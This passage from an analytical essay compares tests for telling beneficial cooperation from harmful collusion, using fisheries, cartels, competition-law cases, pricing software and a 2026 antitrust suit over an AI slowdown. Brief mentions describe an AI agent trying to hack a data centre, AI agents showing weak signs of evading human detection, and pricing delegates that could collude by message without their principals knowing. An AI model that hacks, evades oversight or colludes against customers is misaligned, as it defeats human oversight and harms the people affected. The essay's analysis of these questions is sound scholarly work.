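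At the efficient effort of 0.35, buyers receive about 45 per cent of the improvement over unrestrained use. The test doesn't define a fair share, so it can't determine whether that is enough. If buyers had to receive at least half, the fishers would stop cutting effort near 0.37, which is close to the efficient level only because of the numbers used here.

Taken literally, the test forbids the limit on the small lake, because buyers there receive no share of the gain. A rule that stops two firms from saving their own fish just because nobody else benefits is hard to defend. The test would make more sense if it required outsiders to receive a share only where the restraint puts them at risk.

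### Waste avoided or money moved

The waste test allows restraint when the gain comes from saving something real, such as fish or time, and forbids it when the gain comes from charging outsiders more. One way to apply it is to hold the price fixed and check whether the participants would still gain by holding back a little more. The firms on the small lake would gain until their total effort had fallen from 8 boat-days to 6. The two sellers would not, because at a fixed price of 4 every unit they withheld would cost them 4. The ring also fails the test, because the bidders would gain nothing by keeping one member out of the auction if the winner had to pay 80 in any case.

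On the regional lake, the check has to proceed in small steps. Comparing an effort of 0.8 directly with 0.18 combines the effects of conservation and cartel behavior. It makes almost all of the gain look like avoided waste, since the fishers save 0.124 on effort and collect only 0.009 through the higher price. When effort falls from 0.35 to 0.18, the fishers save 0.034 on effort, lose 0.053 on fish they no longer sell, and collect an extra 0.059 from buyers who pay more for the rest. Without the price rise, they would have been 0.019 worse off.

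If the fishers cut effort in small steps, the check stops them at 0.35, the efficient point, because at a fixed price they gain from a cut only while the effort costs more than buyers would pay for the fish it adds. Under the total-surplus test, they can continue to 0.18 because the large savings from conservation offset the later harm to buyers.

A restraint can pass the waste test and still hurt people. Going from 0.5 to 0.35 passes, although buyers lose 0.027. The fixed-price check also misses harms other than higher prices. If two shops agree to close on Sundays, both save on wages and would gain even if prices never changed, but customers who can only shop on Sundays lose. The check therefore has to treat worse service as a price rise.

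Participants may also describe competition itself as waste. Rivals would happily save the money they spend on advertising and longer opening hours. Farrell and Katz think a claim of "excessive competition" is unlikely to succeed as a defence of price fixing, and quote the US Supreme Court's refusal to accept that competition can itself be unreasonable.

### Judging conduct instead of results

The conduct test forbids restraint that relies on an agreement, on secrecy or on punishing defectors. Participants can apply it without predicting prices, because they know what they have agreed. Conduct may also be a good guide to harm. Green and colleagues point out that the folk theorem shows which high prices could last but not how firms settle on one, and that settling on one often takes communication. Petrol retailers can read one another's signs, yet Canadian investigators found that retailers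 had phoned each other to agree on prices.

Farrell and Katz argue that American antitrust law considers both conduct and results, forbidding only acts that damage competition in an ordinary sense and also harm consumers or efficiency. A test of results alone could forbid an inefficient new firm from entering a market, since its entry can lower total surplus, but Farrell and Katz would be surprised if any court stopped it.

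Without the part about harm, the conduct test forbids good arrangements. For example, it forbids an arrangement in which fishers publish a catch limit and fine anyone who exceeds it, because they have made an agreement and punish defectors. A test based on secrecy would allow this arrangement, since the fishers hide nothing, but it would also allow a cartel that published its price list. A comment on *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a 2026 forum post, proposed defining collusion as a secret agreement. A reply pointed out that friends who secretly plan a surprise party aren't colluding, unless the guest of honour hates the party. The reply also noted that many people had called the behaviour of OpenAI's agents collusion, although investigators had found only rare, weak signs that the agents were trying to evade human detection.

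Punishment is no more reliable as a criterion. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) observes that most fully competitive markets also show something like punishment, because a firm whose rival cuts its price has good reason to cut its own. The paper distinguishes this from costly punishment, in which a firm gives up short-term profit in a way that only makes sense as part of a plan to discipline its rival. The distinction helps, but the paper accepts that punishment without this sacrifice may sometimes be enough to sustain collusion.

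Prices can also rise without any punishment, as in the bookshop example where one program never reacts to its rival. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that this can happen with a wide range of software. One seller uses a program that learns to do about as well as the best fixed price would have done in hindsight. The other can then use any pricing policy that earns it at least as much as choosing prices at random. Prices settle well above cost, and numerical results suggest they reach 74 per cent of the monopoly price or more. Hartline denies that this is collusion and insists that a seller must always have some reasonable strategy that doesn't count as colluding. That requirement is sound for assigning blame, but customers still pay the higher prices.

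Rose and colleagues propose a definition that requires both communication and harmful action, but they count observing another agent's past actions as communication. Two petrol stations that read each other's signs would therefore qualify, as would two boats that watch each other's catch. The outside party's decision about which actions are harmful separates the two cases, and making that decision requires one of the other tests.

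### Asking the outsiders

The acceptance test allows restraint if the outsiders would agree to it. Outsiders often know things that nobody else can calculate. On the shared network link, for example, the video customers can say whether they would rather have fewer packets that arrive sooner. The surprise party also passes easily, because the guest is glad it happened. Participants who want to do something harmful can offer to compensate the outsiders, whereas under the total-surplus test that compensation is only hypothetical.

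Under this test, someone has to speak for the outsiders. A seller at an auction can refuse a bad deal in person, but drivers can't easily negotiate with petrol stations. Farrell and Katz note that consumers play a limited role even in competition cases, because they are numerous and unorganized and each has little at stake. But if every outsider had a veto, any one of them could demand most of the gain in return for consent. If a regulator or a delegate instead guesses what outsiders would say, it has to work from the outsiders' interests, which leads back to the no-harm or fair-share test.

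It also matters whose refusal counts. In the forum post's hypothetical case, a monitoring AI reports an AI agent that tries to hack a data centre. The agent could complain that the monitor and the humans had colluded against it. A commenter gives a more ordinary example, in which two friends improve a business plan together and a competing firm suffers. The firm would never have agreed to that, but most people regard it as fair competition.

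### Compared with what?

Whether a restraint passes a test can depend on the benchmark. Hartline uses the competitive benchmark from economics, which is the equilibrium of a game played only once. In the two-seller market, this is the lower price that the cartel replaced, and on a lake that anyone may fish, it is unrestrained fishing. The same definition therefore protects buyers from a cartel but makes overfishing the baseline for judging restraint on the lake.

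Even the effort level that counts as "acting alone" depends on who has access to the lake. If many boats have access, independent effort is 0.8. If only two firms hold licences and each maximizes its own profit, effort settles near 0.30, because each firm is large enough to notice its own effect on the stock and the price. A third possible benchmark is the effort that gives the best available outcome, 0.35. The table compares the regional cartel with all three.

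| Benchmark | Effort | Effect of the cartel on total surplus | Effect of the cartel on buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many boats, none holding back | 0.80 | +0.111 | −0.010 |
| Two licensed firms acting alone | 0.30 | −0.033 | −0.056 |
| Best available outcome | 0.35 | −0.035 | −0.075 |

The cartel passes the total-surplus test when compared with unrestrained use, which would ruin the lake, but fails it against the other two benchmarks. Its members would therefore prefer unrestrained use as the benchmark.

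The best available outcome is a suitable standard for some systems. *Colosseum* (2026), which audits AI agents that should be working together on a common task, measures collusion by how far the group falls short of the best result it could have reached. In a market, almost everyone would fail that standard. The two sellers acting independently produce a total surplus of 64, but the most their market could produce is 72, so they would fall short by 8 without having cooperated at all. Merger policy uses a less demanding standard. According to Farrell and Katz, American officials generally check that a merger doesn't reduce welfare, without asking whether a different merger would have been better.

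Kaplow shows that the harm from a given price rise also depends on the starting price. In the two-seller market, raising the price from 0 to 1 costs buyers 11.5 but lowers total surplus by only 0.5, because sellers gain almost all of what buyers lose. Raising it from 5 to 6 costs buyers 6.5 and lowers total surplus by 5.5. Price rises in competitive markets therefore look worst under a consumer surplus standard, whereas under a total surplus standard they look worst where prices were already high. Kaplow notes that most merger regimes claim to protect consumers but are stricter in markets that were already less competitive, which fits total surplus better. According to Ross and Winter, the calculation in the Canadian propane case greatly understated the loss in total surplus because it assumed that the pre-merger price equaled cost.

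Idowu and colleagues recommend a separate baseline for each field, but warn that in new applications of AI agents nobody may know what competitive behaviour looks like. For these reasons, someone other than the participants should choose the benchmark, and it should be something that could realistically happen without the restraint. If a fisheries agency would otherwise set its own limit, the comparison should be with that limit rather than with unrestrained use.

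### Outsiders who gain and outsiders who lose

The lake figures so far describe the long run, after the stock has adjusted, but consumers are worse off at first. Suppose the regional lake starts with its stock at 20 per cent of the natural level and the fishers cut effort from 0.8 to 0.5, the level that gives the largest long-run catch. In the first year, the catch falls from 0.16 to 0.10, the price rises from 1 to 1.30, and consumer surplus falls from 0.064 to 0.025. The catch is back to 0.16 by the third year and keeps growing, and consumer surplus eventually reaches 0.156.

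Someone who buys fish from this lake for the first two years and then moves away only loses from the limit. Someone who stays for five years gains overall, and people who start fishing decades later inherit a stock of 50 per cent instead of 20. Applied to each person separately, the no-harm test forbids the limit because of the buyers who leave early. That can't be right, since it would rule out almost any attempt to rebuild an overfished lake. Applied to buyers as a group over many years, the test allows the limit, but only by letting gains to later buyers make up for losses to earlier ones. The test's main attraction was that it avoided such trade-offs.

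The total-surplus test allows the limit if later years are given enough weight. Under the acceptance test, present buyers can object but future fishers can't. Compensation would help, because over the first two years the fishers earn about 0.08 more than before and buyers lose about 0.06. The fishers could therefore make up the buyers' loss by the end of the second year and still be better off.

### The tests side by side

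The waste test, applied in small steps, handles these cases best of the six. It identifies the point where conservation ends, and applying it doesn't require weighing fishers against buyers. It misses losses that don't show up in prices, so it has to be used with the no-harm test, which needs a benchmark that the participants didn't pick. Agreements, secrecy and punishment are more useful as evidence of possible wrongdoing than as the definition of it.

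The table uses the independent benchmark, with open access to the regional lake, and long-run figures for both lakes. Every row except the last assumes that the participants have an agreement. For the network link, the table counts only the third person who shares it.

| Case | Total surplus | No harm | Fair share | Waste | Conduct | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lake, fixed price | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Allows | Forbids | Indifferent |
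| Shared network link | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
| Regional lake, effort 0.35 | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
| Regional lake, effort 0.20 | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Indifferent |
| Regional lake, effort 0.18 | Allows | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Two-seller cartel | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
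| Bidding ring | Indifferent | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Pricing software without threats | Indifferent | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |

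## How competition law separates cooperation from cartels

Judges and competition authorities cannot choose freely among the six tests, because statutes and earlier decisions already combine several of them. In both Europe and the United States, they first look for an agreement and then consider its effects. The two systems differ on which benefits can excuse an agreement and when firms may plead those benefits.

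### The four European conditions

Article 101(1) of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) exempts those that firms can prove meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. It must give consumers a fair share of the benefit. Every restriction in it must be indispensable to that benefit. Finally, it must not allow the firms to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

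Suppose the regional fishers, whose catch affects both the stock and the price, have to defend a catch limit. A recovering stock improves production, because each day's fishing lands more. But European Commission guidelines from 2004 exclude savings that come merely from market power. Firms that fix prices spend less on production because they sell less, and they can't count that saving as a benefit. The fuel the fishers save by cutting effort from 0.35 to 0.18 is excluded for the same reason. The efficiency condition therefore works much like the waste test.

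Under the same guidelines, a fair share means at least enough to make up for what consumers lose. This makes the condition close to the no-harm test, and the firms on the small lake no longer fail it, because their buyers lose nothing. The condition applies to consumers as a group, and their benefits may arrive late, although a longer delay calls for larger benefits. A plan to rebuild the stock could therefore still qualify if it made fish expensive for two years.

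Like the fair-share test, the indispensability condition would rule out adding a minimum price to the catch limit. An agreement that meets the other three conditions must still meet the condition on competition. Fishers who supply most of a region's fish would have to show that they still compete with one another in selling it, or that buyers have enough alternatives.

Until 2004 firms could notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an exemption. Now they assess their own agreements and defend them if someone objects. A delegate that relied on Article 101(3) would have to assess whether an agreement met the conditions before it acted, and its principal might have to prove years later that it did.

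### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts that restrain trade. Since every contract restrains somebody's trade, the Supreme Court held in *Standard Oil* (1911) that the section bans only unreasonable restraints. For some agreements, judges no longer ask whether the restraint was reasonable. Rivals who fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers break the law "per se", or automatically, regardless of their reasons or the effect on prices.

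Judges assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which the Supreme Court set out in three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also benefits competition. The plaintiff can then win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would achieve those benefits. This third step is close to the European requirement of indispensability.

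Automatic illegality shortens trials and makes it easier for firms to know what to avoid, but it also prohibits some harmless agreements. If the firms on the small lake agreed to limit their catch and a court treated the agreement as automatically illegal, they could not defend themselves by proving that buyers paid the same price as before.

American courts also accept a narrower range of benefits than European authorities do. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cut-price engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh safety against competition and said that argument should be made to Congress. European authorities have accepted environmental benefits under Article 101(3).

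### Fishing agreements without a public limit

In the early 1950s nearly all the commercial shrimp and oyster fishermen in five Mississippi ports belonged to one association. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Gulf Coast Shrimpers and Oystermans Association v. United States* (1956), a nine-member "price control committee" raised or lowered the price depending on the season and the catch. A member who sold for less could lose the proceeds and be fined and suspended. Members boycotted packing companies that bought from anyone else. In July 1951 several hundred of them picketed the docks at Pascagoula, and some used force to stop out-of-state fishermen from selling their shrimp.

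The court upheld the association's conviction under the Sherman Act. The fishermen had argued that they were workers in a union, but many of them owned, operated and licensed their own boats. A federal statute allows fishermen to market their catch together, but the court held that the association had gone beyond it by shutting out everyone who didn't trade at its prices.

In *Conservation Through Collusion*, Adler (2004) argues that decisions like this one have obstructed conservation, because a group of fishers that wants to protect a stock must restrict output, the conduct most suspect under antitrust law. Adler's shorter version of the argument, *Conservation Cartels*, draws on a study of the Mississippi association by the economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap. They found that the association set separate minimum prices for shrimp of different sizes. The minimum was generally no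 higher than the market price for large shrimp but usually above it for small shrimp, so packers had little reason to buy small shrimp and boats waited until later in the season, when the shrimp had grown. Some years after the prosecution, the government adopted rules with the same aim.

If these findings are right, at least part of the association's gain was avoided waste, since a shrimp left in the water for a few more weeks is worth more. But the case is weaker evidence for Adler than it might seem, because the fishermen's defence was about labour law and the judges' opinion doesn't discuss conservation. A better example is *Manaka v. Monterey Sardine Industries*, in which a fisherman sued a boat owners' association that had kept him out of the California sardine trade. The court considered conservation but held that it left the association "not freed from the restrictive provisions of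 the anti-trust act". California's sardine catch fell from more than 500,000 tons a year in the 1930s to under 20,000 by the early 1950s, though Adler concedes that the fishery might have collapsed anyway.

Adler also defends the boycotts and exclusive contracts, which look like the worst part of these schemes. Adler argues that a catch limit fails if members cheat or newcomers take the fish that members leave behind, and that nobody can watch every boat, but an association can watch a few canneries. This is true, but it applies equally to a cartel, which also has to stop cheats and newcomers. The same contracts could enforce an effort of either 0.35 or 0.18 on the regional lake.

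Adler asks only that judges apply the rule of reason, not that they grant immunity, so that fishers could at least present evidence about the stock. That seems right for a fishery open to anyone. But a judge would still have to decide how much restraint the stock needed, and the best-informed witnesses would be the fishers, who would also have the most to gain from exaggerating it.

### How an outside cap changes the analysis

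In 1997, four companies that caught and processed Pacific whiting at sea off the American west coast avoided this difficulty because the government had already limited their total catch. It set a total for the year and reserved 34 per cent for ships like theirs. Each company could keep fishing until that share ran out, so, as the Justice Department (1997) explained, each had reason to catch as much as possible as fast as possible. The companies proposed to divide the share among themselves in advance.

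Mundt MacGregor's *Whiting Conservation Cooperative Request For Business Review Letter* (1997), which the law firm wrote for one of the companies, describes the expected gains from cooperation. The group's share for the year was about 70,400 tonnes. Each tonne of whiting yielded between 120 and 200 kilograms of finished product, depending partly on how efficiently the crew processed it. Ships racing each other catch fish faster than they can process it well. The companies estimated that cooperation would raise productivity by 18 to 24 per cent. They would also be freer to avoid shoals mixed with salmon and rockfish, some of which were dangerously scarce.

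The Department replied that it did not expect the agreement to harm competition "in the regulated output setting", meaning under the government's cap. The four ships' owners would catch 70,400 tonnes with or without the agreement, but without it they would race for the fish. They could not raise the price by landing less, so any gain had to come from lower costs or better processing. A binding cap therefore applies the waste test in practice, because it holds the price effect fixed and leaves only the real savings. It also means the judge does not have to decide how much fish should be left in the sea.

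The cap protects buyers only if the participants use all of it. A group that held an entire quota could leave some fish uncaught and sell the rest at a higher price. The whiting companies had little to gain from doing so. Most whiting is made into surimi, a fish paste, but whiting supplied only about 4 per cent of the world's surimi, and buyers could use other fish. The companies also promised not to discuss processing, marketing or sales with each other, and could expel a member who did.

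One clause is harder to justify. The companies agreed not to expand into the neighbouring "mothership" business, in which processing ships buy fish from smaller boats. According to the letter, this would keep the companies' spare ships from competing with the existing motherships. It could not reduce the total catch, because the motherships had their own quota, but the owners of the small boats might have welcomed more bidders for their fish.

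American law also did not protect every buyer. Three of the four companies belonged to an export association that held a government certificate allowing its members to agree on surimi prices in certain foreign markets. Asian customers bought most American whiting surimi. They were also outside the arrangement, but the Sherman Act chiefly protects American consumers.

Congress has since gone further for some fisheries. A later Justice Department letter about boats that catch Alaskan fish refers to an antitrust exemption for harvesting cooperatives in the American Fisheries Act. Adler accepts that the law is more tolerant where a public limit exists. The remaining complaint concerns fisheries where the government has set no limit or a bad one, which is where private restraint could do the most good.

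### Washing machines and chickens

Product standards pose a similar problem, because firms can jointly withdraw a cheap product on the grounds that it harms someone. In the late 1990s, almost all the firms that made or imported washing machines in Europe agreed to stop selling the least efficient models. Their trade association, CECED, set out terms that required them to drop most machines in energy classes D and E after 1999 and to aim for average electricity use of 0.24 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of washing.

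The agreement reduced choice and was likely to raise prices, so it needed an exemption. The Commission's decision is dated January 1999, but Agence Europe's *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines* (2000) reported that it was announced in February 2000. The Commission calculated that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months. It also counted the benefits of cleaner air, which it valued at more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. In the Commission's view, these benefits would have given consumers a fair share even if individual buyers had saved nothing. Competition survived because the manufacturers could still compete on price, brand and technical features.

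The Dutch competition authority, ACM, reached the opposite result in 2015. Producers, processors and supermarkets had agreed to replace ordinary supermarket chicken with the "Chicken of Tomorrow", a slower-growing bird with somewhat more space. Shoppers would no longer find the cheapest chicken in the shops. ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* explains that the benefits to consumers had to exceed the harm, but did not.

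To measure the benefits, ACM commissioned a survey in which people chose between packets of chicken that differed in price, animal welfare and environmental effects. Someone who picks a packet that costs €2 more and has better animal welfare values the improvement at €2 or more. From many such choices, researchers can estimate what people would pay for each feature. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Valuing sustainability* (2015) reports that consumers would pay 82 cents a kilo for the improvements, mostly for animal welfare, while the extra cost was €1.46. The average consumer would therefore have lost 64 cents on each kilo.

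ACM's calculation is clear, but it counts a chicken's suffering only to the extent that shoppers will pay to reduce it. The Commission, by contrast, had given full weight to the harm air pollution did to people who never bought a washing machine. If ACM had counted the birds as outsiders in their own right, a survey of shoppers could not have settled the matter.

Another weakness of the survey is that people answer according to the market they know. What they would pay for better chicken may depend on what their neighbours buy, so if the ordinary product disappeared, shoppers might come to see the better one as normal and be content to pay for it.

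A test based on willingness to pay also leaves little room for joint standards. If consumers would pay more than the improvement costs, a single supermarket can usually sell the better chicken at a profit without an agreement. If they would pay less, the agreement fails the fair-share condition. The exceptions are cases where the first firm to move would suffer although everyone would gain if all moved, or where the benefit goes mainly to people other than the buyer. Cleaner air mainly benefits other people, which helps explain why the washing-machine makers succeeded.

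Later events give ACM's refusal some support. ACM found in *Welfare of today's chicken and that of the 'Chicken of Tomorrow'* that supermarkets and producers had launched their own schemes after 2015 and that the fastest-growing breeds had practically vanished from the shelves, so an agreement was apparently not indispensable. However, ACM was assessing the results of its own decision, and nobody can say how quickly standards would have risen if it had approved the deal.

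### Who may decide

The political philosopher Rutger Claassen and the competition lawyer Anna Gerbrandy, in *Doing Good Together* (2018), treat cooperation between firms for the public good as a problem of political legitimacy. Someone has to decide how much the price of chicken may rise to improve the birds' welfare, and it is not obvious that poultry companies are entitled to make that decision.

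The companies know the costs best, but nobody elected them, and they can choose causes that suit them. A competition authority is more independent, though its staff are experts on markets and have no special standing on animal welfare. ACM's survey can be seen as a way round this, since it took the values from consumers' own choices. But the survey leaves out people who don't buy the product, and people may want different things as voters than as shoppers.

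A legislature has the best claim to decide, and several of the cases support this. The court in *Manaka* objected that no legislation had authorized the sardine association's restrictions, and the Supreme Court told the engineers to take their argument to Congress. Since December 2021, EU legislation has allowed farmers to agree with one another and with other firms in the supply chain on sustainability standards above the legal minimum, including standards for animal welfare, if the restrictions on competition are indispensable to meeting those standards. The farmers no longer have to show that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. An agreement much like the Chicken of Tomorrow might therefore be lawful today.

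Fish stocks can collapse while legislatures debate. The whiting case offers a practical division of work, in which a public body decides how much restraint is needed and the participants, who understand their own costs, decide how to share it. Delegates could negotiate the shares well, but they have no better claim than their principals to decide how much restraint is needed.

### The gap for delegates

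All these cases began with a provable agreement. Firms that charge the same high price without one are generally within the law. The US Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a plaintiff cannot proceed by alleging only parallel conduct, because rivals may have made the same choice independently. European law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, but these still require some form of contact. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that firms may adapt intelligently to what their rivals do. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1993), it added that parallel prices prove collusion only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

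Courts have a good reason for this restraint. Suppose a judge found two petrol station owners guilty of keeping prices high merely because each read the other's sign. The judge would have to order them to stop, but it's hard to say what they should do instead. An order to ignore a rival's price would also prevent ordinary competition, since an owner has to see a price cut to match it. An order to charge a particular price would make the court a price regulator.

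Competition law's failure to reach sellers who coordinate without communicating was tolerable when people set prices, because they usually had to talk before they could coordinate. AI delegates may learn to coordinate without talking. In Harrington's bookshop example, customers overpay but a prosecutor would have no offence to charge.

Competition law applies when people use software to carry out an agreement between them. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters online, pleaded guilty in the United States to agreeing on prices with competitors and writing code to apply the agreement. In Lithuania, the operator of the online travel system Eturas sent agencies a message that it would cap their discounts at 3 per cent, then built the cap into the software. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that courts could presume that agencies which knew of the message had joined in, unless they distanced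 themselves from it.

Delegates that can write to one another raise a harder problem, which the courts have not yet settled. If two of them agree on a price by message, they have clearly communicated, but their principals may not know about it. The Court of Justice faced a similar problem in *VM Remonts* (2016), where an independent contractor had coordinated bids. It ruled that a client is responsible if the contractor worked under its direction, if the client knew of the plan and meant to contribute to it, or if the client could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk. By analogy, a principal who lets a delegate negotiate freely with rivals and tells it only to maximize profit would have a weak defence.

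### Pricing algorithms in late 2026

Lawmakers have concentrated on a different arrangement, in which many firms take price recommendations from the same supplier. The American company RealPage sold software that used other landlords' confidential data to recommend rents. The Justice Department sued in 2024, and in November 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement. It would require any confidential data used to train RealPage's pricing models to be at least 12 months old, and would bar the company from using competing landlords' current confidential data to recommend rents.

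Competitors do not form an agreement merely by using the same supplier. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against Las Vegas hotels that each licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs no longer argued that the hotels had agreed among themselves, and the software did not pass one hotel's confidential data to another.

Two states, New York and California, have passed their own laws. New York's, in force since December 2025, forbids landlords to set rents on the advice of software that gathers and analyses information from several landlords to coordinate them. Landlords can be liable if they do so knowingly or recklessly. California's, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It forbids using a "common pricing algorithm", meaning any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices, as part of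 an agreement to restrain trade. It also forbids coercing others into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends. The law makes it easier to bring a case, because plaintiffs no longer have to present facts at the outset that tend to rule out independent action.

California's definition does not distinguish between public and confidential data, so it might cover two shops whose delegates run on the same commercial AI model and read each other's websites. Even then the shops would be liable only if there was also an agreement or coercion.

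The EU has relied on its existing law. In guidelines from 2023, the Commission warned that firms are responsible for the algorithms they use, much as they are for their employees, and that conduct illegal offline will very probably also be illegal when software carries it out.

| Rule | What makes a delegate's pricing unlawful | Two separate delegates that only read posted prices |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | An agreement that unreasonably restrains trade | Not covered |
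| Article 101 | An agreement or a concerted practice | Not covered without some contact |
| California | A shared pricing method, plus an agreement or coercion | Not covered |
| New York | Software that coordinates several landlords' rents | Arguable for landlords, not covered for others |

American firms that want to cooperate openly also lack up-to-date advice. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. By July 2026 they were working on a replacement. Antitrust specialists surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) wanted the new version to restore "safe harbors", which are conditions under which firms can rely on the agencies not to challenge them. Several also asked for a clear position on pricing software from outside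 vendors, especially software that uses confidential data from several rivals.

### The dispute over slowing AI development

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the companies that build the most capable AI models to slow their progress together so that safety could catch up. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to rivals that don't, but if all of them slow down, each has more time for testing and none falls behind.

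On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges that the four companies agreed to limit how fast their competing products improve (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make paid AI subscriptions worth less (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They want triple damages and an order to end the alleged arrangement.

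The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses and rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for one. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this sequence as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating and understood the legal risk.

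Seeking a waiver is weak evidence that a plan is illegal, because firms with a harmless plan also have reason to ask whether it is legal, as the whiting companies did before they divided their quota. Praising a rival's essay doesn't commit a company to following it. The admission that the companies had been working together matters more, because it shows contact, which plaintiffs in cases about parallel conduct often struggle to prove. But it doesn't show whether the companies agreed on a slower pace or only discussed how to test their models.

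If there was an agreement, how a court would treat it depends largely on its content. Common safety tests would resemble the washing-machine standard, and an American court would probably weigh their effects. A ceiling on how fast models may improve looks more like a limit on output, and the plaintiffs could ask the court to condemn it without weighing its effects. Even under the rule of reason, the engineers' case makes it hard for the defendants to argue that the public is safer with less competition. On this view of the law, the plaintiffs do not need to allege that the safety concerns are false, and they have not done so.

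The companies' better argument is that a dangerous product can harm people who never subscribed to it, so competition gives each company too little reason to be careful. If so, restraint could benefit far more outsiders than it harms. Under Article 101(3) they could at least make that argument, but they would have to show that subscribers were no worse off overall, that shared tests without a speed limit would not be enough, and that real competition remained.

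The plaintiffs also have a problem of proof. To show what subscribers lost, they must estimate how fast the models would have improved without the alleged agreement, but they sued within a week of the essay.

American officials were skeptical of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when AI companies seek exemptions while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. By October the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators, and a Law360 headline summarized the administration's response: *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The worry is that established companies would use safety rules to keep newcomers out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the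 Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, although they too propose a structure for safety talks.

Most of the antitrust specialists surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to industries' long history of using safety as a cover for standards that hurt competition. Another feared that if agencies began to trade off competition against safety, they would soon have to consider every other social goal too. Several recommended the procedure the whiting companies used, in which firms describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object.

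That procedure could clear shared tests or the exchange of information about accidents. It would help less with a limit on the pace of development, because the AI companies would be proposing the limit themselves, whereas the whiting companies proposed only how to divide a total that the government had already fixed. One of the specialists preferred direct regulation for this reason, and observed that the developers' incentives had not led them to put safety first. The plaintiffs might not object, since they say they have nothing against the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law has long protected firms that lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition.

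## Universalization when only the participants count

Competition law mostly judges agreements that firms have already made. A principal could instead give its delegate a universalization rule to follow from the start. Such a rule judges an action by what would happen if everyone relevant acted the same way. It is a natural candidate because people already ask "what if everyone did this?" to discourage overfishing and littering. Samoylenko, in *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, prompted language models with a universalization rule in a game about shared computing resources.

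The economist John Roemer has worked out a mathematical version of universalization. It stops fishers from overfishing without threats or altruism, but two competing sellers who follow it produce the cartel output.

### Roemer's rule

An ordinary self-interested player asks which choice is best for it, given what the others are doing. *How we cooperate … perhaps* (Roemer, 2015) describes a player who instead asks which single choice it would most like everyone to make. If all the players have the same options and the same payoffs, they agree on the answer, which Roemer calls the simple Kantian equilibrium. The name refers to Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that they could will to become universal laws.

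In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a player compares only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and prefers mutual cooperation. In the game where each participant earns q(12 − Q), the player imagines both participants choosing the same q. Each would then earn q(12 − 2q), which is largest at q = 3.

Roemer's Kantian player doesn't have to care about anyone else. Roemer credits the idea to Brekke and colleagues, in whose 2003 model people ask which action would maximize social welfare if everyone took it, but his player asks only about her own payoff. Natalie Gold makes the same point in her 2020 review of Roemer's book, writing that the Kantian player still works out what is best for herself but no longer treats other people's choices as fixed.

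Players often differ, though. A fisher with a fast boat and one with a slow boat may not want everyone to work the same number of days. Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, therefore defines a version in which everyone changes by the same factor. A set of choices is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if no player would like to multiply all the choices by a common number. A fisher who is thinking of working 10 per cent longer asks whether she would want every fisher to work 10 per cent longer. (There is also an additive version, in which everyone adds or subtracts the same amount.)

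Suppose two participants in the 12 − Q game each start at the independent benchmark of 4. If both multiplied their choice by r, each would earn 4r(12 − 8r), which is largest at r = ¾. Both would therefore like everyone to cut back by a quarter, to 3. Once the total is 6, neither wants everyone to scale their choices any further.

Choices of 1 and 5, which would earn the participants 6 and 30, also pass because they too add up to 6. Roemer writes that the simple and multiplicative versions coincide in symmetric games, but here they do so only if the participants choose equally. The multiplicative rule fixes the total but not the shares, so sellers who followed it could all cut output by the same percentage and keep their existing market shares.

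### What the efficiency theorem covers

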